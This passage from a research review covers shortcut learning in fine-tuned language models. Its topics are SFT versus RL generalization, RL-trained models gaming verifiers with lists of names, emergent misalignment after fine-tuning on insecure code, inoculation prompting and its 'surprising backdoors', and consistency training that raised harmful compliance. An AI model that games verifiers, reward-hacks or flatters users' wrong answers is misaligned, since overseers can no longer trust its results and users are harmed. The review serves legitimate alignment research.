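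*Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou et al., 2025) reported a similar advantage for RL in small vision-language models on object detection, classification and visual mathematics. It too measured OOD accuracy and did not test for a particular shortcut.

### A fixed prompt as a shortcut

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether SFT models ignore the stated rule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

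After SFT, both models solved over 90% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with new names. Early in training, most of their answers still used the names in the prompt, but that share soon dropped sharply. SFT had therefore taught the models to ignore an instruction they could previously follow.

To confirm this, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test in which the prompt asks for numbers but the scorer accepts only the old words, so a model can succeed only by ignoring the instruction. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in OOD accuracy, because it shows what the models did instead of following the instruction.

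As a remedy, Lin and colleagues made the instruction informative. For each training example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and listed their meanings in the prompt. Because no word kept the same meaning throughout the data, the model could reproduce the answers only by reading the list. Separately, they trained on chains of thought, which are answers that include the reasoning steps. The table gives success rates for Qwen on Sokoban.

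| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Numbers as names | Fake test | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt, answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed prompt, chains of thought | 100% | 80% | 3% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts, chains of thought | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% |
| RL | 90% | 69% | 0% | 10% |

Varied prompts removed the shortcut but did not improve performance on harder puzzles; only chains of thought did. Penalizing distance from the original model also weakened the shortcut in some runs, though this usually lowered in-distribution accuracy. With chains of thought and a fixed prompt, Llama still solved 32% of the fake test, so writing out the reasoning does not reliably make a model use the instructions.

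In the card game, a fixed prompt explains only part of Chu and colleagues' results. Llama behaved as it did in Sokoban, solving 71% of ordinary hands, none of the hands in which face cards were worth 5, and 68% of the fake test. Qwen solved only 1% of the fake test, but its accuracy still fell from 61% to 23% when face cards were worth 5, so its errors must have another cause. When jacks, queens and kings were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, the two models reached just 7% and 6% with varied prompts alone. Adding chains of thought raised both to 89%, compared with 80% and 76% for RL. The larger numbers therefore seem to have been a major obstacle too.

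Chu and colleagues had tried more diverse SFT data, which included mistaken attempts and the verifier's replies. OOD accuracy still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than the data. But those examples all used the same rule, so the model could still fit them without reading it.

Lin and colleagues' claim that SFT can match RL needs some qualification. Their SFT models learned from the chains of thought of another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only those with correct answers. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its average score over the tests, including the OOD ones. The RL baseline was weak in places. With RL, Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The result about fixed prompts does not depend on any of this.

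### The difficulty and quantity of the training examples

RL may also generalize better because, unlike SFT, it learns from only some of the prompts. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that GRPO learns only from prompts the model gets right some of the time. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training.

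They tested this on vision-language models. They sorted training images into easy (all eight answers right), medium (some right) and hard (none right), then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ImageNet classes. The OOD sets are ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

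| Training images | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R (OOD) | ImageNet-A (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short initial training | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Medium and hard images improved in-distribution accuracy equally, but only the hard ones reduced out-of-distribution accuracy. On a second task, locating an object from a description, the hard examples did little harm to this model. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produce larger gradients, which may explain why a small share of them can have a large effect.

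Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to match or beat RL on average. Across four OOD test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% with ordinary SFT, 59.5% with GRPO, 60.4% with SFT on medium examples and 61.1% with SFT on easy and medium examples. (The paper prints the last average as 62.10%, but the four scores it lists average 61.10%.) These runs used LoRA. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, ImageNet-R accuracy was 35.0% with SFT, 50.6% with GRPO and 45.0% with SFT on medium examples. Filtering recovered about two thirds of RL's advantage in that test, so something else in RL must account for the rest.

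None of these tests isolates a shortcut, and difficulty filtering could increase a model's reliance on one. Suppose a model already follows a shortcut and correctly answers minority examples, which contradict the shortcut, only 1% of the time. The chance that all eight of its answers to such an example are wrong is $0.99^8$, or 92%, so the filter would discard about 92% of these examples. Just Train Twice instead gives them extra weight. Even without the filter, a model trained with GRPO would learn almost nothing from them. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore check which groups of examples the filter removes.

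The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that comparisons often give SFT one answer per prompt while RL learns from several. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per prompt did worse than RL. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced in training, SFT came close. It matched RL when they added about 98,000 wrong answers to equal the total number of answers RL had used, perhaps because wrong answers often contain correct steps.

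The best SFT model did better than RL, but 90% of its training answers came from the RL-trained model. Like Lin and colleagues' result, this shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary. Some of the OOD differences may also reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1, well below chance, probably because its answers weren't in a form the scorer could read.

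*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the evidence against SFT comes from very different conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and another influential study trained only briefly. In addition, many comparisons measure whether fine-tuning preserves old abilities rather than whether new ones carry over to new tasks.

### Shortcuts that earn reward

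RL can also teach a model a new shortcut. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains travelling east or west and asked for a general rule that explains the directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". A verifier accepts both answers if it checks only whether they give every listed train the right direction.

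To distinguish general rules from lists of names, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left the colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one must depend on the names, so this test identifies the shortcut in individual answers. It also caught lists disguised as general rules, such as a GPT-5 answer whose condition was that the train contain one of several cars identified by name.

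The models trained with RL on verifiable rewards, the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, used such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. Together, the models used 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many ways besides RL, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one base model with the same RL procedure and changed only the verifier. When the verifier checked directions on the original trains, a gap between scores on the original and renamed trains appeared midway through training and kept growing. When the verifier renamed the trains, the gap stayed close to zero. This shows that the choice of verifier caused the gap, though only for the one family of logic puzzles they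 tested.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why shortcuts are concentrated on hard tasks. If seven attempts at a real rule fail and one list of names passes, the list gets an advantage of 2.65 and the real attempts get −0.38. Training then discourages the intended method on the problems where the model most needs practice. On an easy task, most real attempts also pass and get the same advantage as the list.

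Correcting the verifier works here, as varying the prompts did in Sokoban, because it changes something that training had held constant. Both fixes require the developer to know what to change. Renaming the trains does not expose every shortcut. If each eastbound train has an unusual combination of colours and shapes, a model could list those combinations instead of the names, and its answer would pass both checks.

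## Unwanted traits learned from narrow fine-tuning data, and inoculation prompting

The shortcuts described so far helped a model reach the right answer or earn a reward. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a trait that its training answers happen to share, which it may then show on unrelated topics. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities. The models then gave harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

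*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

Fine-tuning on harmless answers can also make a model misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on statements of unusual taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

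### The persona account

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is a form of shortcut learning. In their account, the insecure code in the training data was produced by following instructions to hide subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combines a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who hides bad intentions). This correlation is spurious because it results only from how the data were made.

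They describe a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Suppose the malicious persona gives harmful answers to half of general questions and the other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona to 8% on these questions, 4% of the answers will be harmful.

The formula does not explain why the persona spreads beyond programming. $P(p \mid x)$ depends on the prompt, so fine-tuning could raise it only for coding requests and fit the training data just as well. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume the change applies to every prompt. One possible reason is that a general change is simpler to learn than one that depends on the topic, and the training data contain no other topics that would penalise the general change.

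They measured the effect on three datasets, using a 32-billion-parameter model for insecure code and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the other two. They then repeated each run while blocking the largest component of the weight update, which their theorem links to the persona.

| Training data | Measure on unrelated questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Component blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned, all answers | 59.1% | 0.0% |
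| Insecure code | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned, all answers | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 |

The two figures for insecure code differ so much that most of the answers behind the 59.1% must have been incoherent, so the 4.0% is the better estimate of how often the model gave a meaningful harmful answer. Blocking the component barely reduced the narrow skill. The model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before fine-tuning.

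The financial data consisted of 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral Reddit posts. Before fine-tuning, the model's probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration and gun control was 0.336. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 0.137 and the blocked version by 0.061.

This result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning also made the financial advice worse. Its substance score (on a scale from 0 to 5) fell from 1.69 to 0.77, and blocking the component raised it only to 0.99. A method that simply undid part of the fine-tuning would also reduce the political drift and raise this score. Training a model on politically balanced posts from the same forums would help show how much of the drift comes from the slant of the posts.

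### How far the analogy with shortcuts holds

Emergent misalignment fits the behavioural definition of a shortcut. A model that writes insecure code only when someone asks for code can give the same answers to coding requests as a model that acts maliciously everywhere. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish them, even though only the second does harm on other topics.

On Waterbirds, however, the shortcut feature is the background of the input image, which the model uses to predict the label. The persona is a trait of the output. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce it along with everything else in the answers, rather than to infer an answer from it. A Waterbirds background can be replaced with grey, but removing the persona would mean rewriting the training answers.

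Sometimes this would also remove the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bad medical advice cannot be cleanly separated from the misalignment, so they measured task performance by how closely the model's medical answers matched the intended style of bad advice.

The insecure-code data also have no minority group, because every answer carries the trait. Reweighting and Group DRO would have nothing to work with. The situation is closer to the Sokoban puzzles with a fixed prompt. (The financial data do contain neutral posts, but political slant does not predict a label there either.)

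The educational version of the insecure code is the nearest equivalent to a paired edit. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute its result to the model learning an educator's persona instead of a malicious one. But the code was the same in both versions, so the trait must depend on the request as well as the answer. Insecure code suggests malice when it is hidden in the reply to an ordinary request, but not when it is part of a security lesson.

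### How inoculation prompting works

If the request affects which trait a model learns, a developer can change the requests and leave the answers as they are. Tan and colleagues proposed doing this with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea independently (the two papers share a main title). The method has four steps:

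1. Name the unwanted trait and write a short instruction that asks for it.
2. Add the instruction to the training prompts without changing the answers.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

In one test, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Without inoculation, the model learned both traits and kept them on unrelated prompts. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

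The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Training with a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers from models fine-tuned on insecure code, examples of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) or unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction removes the pressure to learn the trait. If the instruction raises the probability that an answer begins in Spanish from 1% to 90%, the loss on that choice falls from 4.6 to 0.1 before any training, so training has much less left to change. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction acting as the stronger feature.

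They also give a rough mathematical model. Let $T_0$ be the strength of a trait in the original model under ordinary prompts, $T_s$ its strength when the prompt contains the instruction, and $T^*$ its strength in the training answers. If training brings the model up to $T^*$ under the instruction, the change there is $T^* - T_s$. A share $k$ of this change carries over to ordinary prompts, which gives a final strength of

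$$T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Suppose the trait has strength 0.1 in the original model and 1 in the training answers, and $k = 1$. An instruction that raises it to 0.9 leaves a final strength of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An irrelevant instruction leaves $T_s$ at 0.1, so the final strength is 1, the same as without inoculation.

The formula also applies to wanted traits, which suggests how the method can go wrong. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers while instructing it to be brief, and the model learned to be playful but learned almost no brevity. When they used empathetic, playful answers and instructed the model to be playful, it learned neither trait. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already accounted for much of the empathy.

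Several controls support the explanation. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues tested two very similar instructions, and only the one that mentioned subtle errors reduced misalignment. They also taught a model to associate the name "Alice" with capital letters and "Bob" with Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

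Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better as inoculation if they drew out more of the unwanted trait before training. The correlation across instructions was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Qwen-2-7B, a base model without instruction training, was an exception. None of the instructions made it write code that merely passed the visible tests before training, yet some still prevented it from learning to do so.

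This explanation also covers the educational framing without requiring the model to learn an educator's persona, since a request for insecure teaching examples already accounts for the insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions still led models trained on the educational data to give misaligned answers, as they did with inoculated models. This fits inoculation better than it fits the simple replacement of one persona by another.

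### The restaurant-review experiment

Wichers and colleagues also tested inoculation on an ordinary shortcut, in which the cue is a feature of the input. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the subjects the review mentioned, such as food or ambiance. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2.

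At test time, they reversed the link, so reviews mentioning ambiance had the lower scores. A model that used the ambiance tag to choose between high and low scores would then choose the wrong half. They measured accuracy for each of the five scores and averaged the results over at least ten training runs.

The inoculation instructions made the correlation explicit, for example with the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With all six versions, the model was more accurate on the reversed reviews than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Describing the correlation worked better than telling the model to give reviews with the ambiance category a higher score.

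As a control, they replaced ambiance in the instructions with food or an irrelevant "shoe size" category. Both versions did much worse than the instructions that named ambiance, so the benefit does not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Telling the model only at test time that any review could have any score regardless of category made little difference.

The tags made the shortcut unusually easy to find. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the tags and linked high scores to mentions of food instead. Inoculation again did better than all the baselines.

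Reweighting could not have produced this result, because the training data contained no counterexamples. Inoculation also needs no group labels, but the developer must know the shortcut well enough to describe it. When the test prompt told the inoculated model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so it had learned to use the cue under that instruction.

### Traits that return under other prompts

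An inoculated model can still show the unwanted trait when the prompt differs from the exact training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" could elicit broadly misaligned answers from inoculated models, although this prompt was not used in training and contained no instruction to be malicious in general.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same with prompts that shared the instruction's keywords or structure, and even with prompts that negated it. They call these surprising backdoors. A likely reason is that inoculation creates a new correlation in the training data. Every answer with the trait comes after the instruction, so the model can learn to associate the trait with a few of the instruction's words instead of its meaning.

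The wording of the training instruction matters too. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection could weaken with longer training, perhaps because training changes how the model responds to the instruction.

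Wichers and colleagues experimented only with supervised fine-tuning. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation in production RL and reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. But an instruction that asks for bad behaviour can also make a model try that behaviour more often during RL, which gives training more instances to reinforce.

### Inoculation adapters

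Inoculation prompting depends on an instruction that can produce the trait before training, which is a problem when the model refuses the instruction or cannot yet follow it. Riché and colleagues (June 2026) replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter. They first train this adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze its weights and, with it attached, train a second adapter on the main data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

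In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher, which it could not use when asked. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher, while inoculation adapters largely did. Adapters also worked when the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the original model refused to produce, and when a base model did not follow instructions reliably.

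Across nine experiments, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left fewer and weaker backdoors than inoculation prompting, but it retained less of the wanted trait on average. Two variants with gates, which control how strongly the adapter acts on each token, retained more but suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more backdoors. The confidence intervals were wide, so the average advantage over the best existing methods is uncertain.

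The adapter also needs data showing the unwanted trait by itself. To get this data for emergent misalignment, the researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to be egregiously misaligned. Writing an instruction takes much less effort, so adapters make the most sense where no instruction works.

### Stratified inoculation

Another weakness of inoculating every example is that the model never sees the wanted behaviour without the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) addresses this with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

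In their main experiments, 5% of the distinct examples were clean. They oversampled this minority group, repeating it to make up 25% of the training examples, and paired it with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbade it. The other 75% showed both traits and kept the inoculation instruction.

They tested six pairs of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The models also retained more of the wanted trait on average. In the three experiments with harmful advice, emergent misalignment was lower too.

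Oversampling explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but gave every example the inoculation instruction, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified method. Varying the prompts on the clean examples also mattered. For a poetic style, more of the unwanted trait appeared when the clean examples had one standard prompt than when every example was inoculated, and less appeared with varied prompts than with the single prompt.

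Treating examples with the unwanted trait as clean by mistake substantially increased the trait's appearance under other prompts, because the model was then trained on the trait without the instruction. Inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm, so it is safer to leave doubtful examples in the inoculated set. A small clean set can be enough, since oversampling the clean examples reduced the unwanted trait even when they made up only 1% of the data.

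The model still showed the trait when the inoculation instruction asked for it. Replacing some of the inoculated answers with clean ones weakened this response roughly in proportion to the share replaced, up to 50%, the highest share tested. Across all prompts that did not ask for the trait, a model trained on a full set of clean examples still showed less of it than one trained with the stratified method, so clean data are still better when a developer can get enough.

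### Consistency training on a model that has the shortcut

Inoculation has to happen during training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training as a possible repair for models that had already learned an unwanted behaviour. This method teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, usually without correct answers from people. One test case was the ambiance shortcut, with the correlation again reversed at test time.

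Five of the seven methods use the model itself to generate new training answers, for example by sampling three answers and keeping the one in which the model is most confident. For the ambiance shortcut, these methods changed the average rate of the unwanted behaviour by less than 4 points. The rate fell in about half of 173 runs and rose in the other half.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) trains it to match its internal activations across the two. The table shows the average change in the unwanted behaviour in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of 20 runs that improved.

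| Behaviour already learned | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Ambiance shortcut | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Neither result for the ambiance shortcut is statistically significant, so BCT may help, but there is not enough evidence from these runs to conclude that it does. If each run were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

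Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviours that vary between prompts and strengthens stable ones. The ambiance shortcut does not fit this explanation well, because a model that gives a high score to every review mentioning ambiance is very consistent, so the training might be expected to strengthen the shortcut. For the methods that generate answers, a simpler explanation is that the new answers contain the same shortcut, so training on them does not push the model to change.

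Across the experiments, consistency training also had the side effect of making models more compliant with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who used consistency training to repair a shortcut would therefore need to retest the model's safety afterwards.
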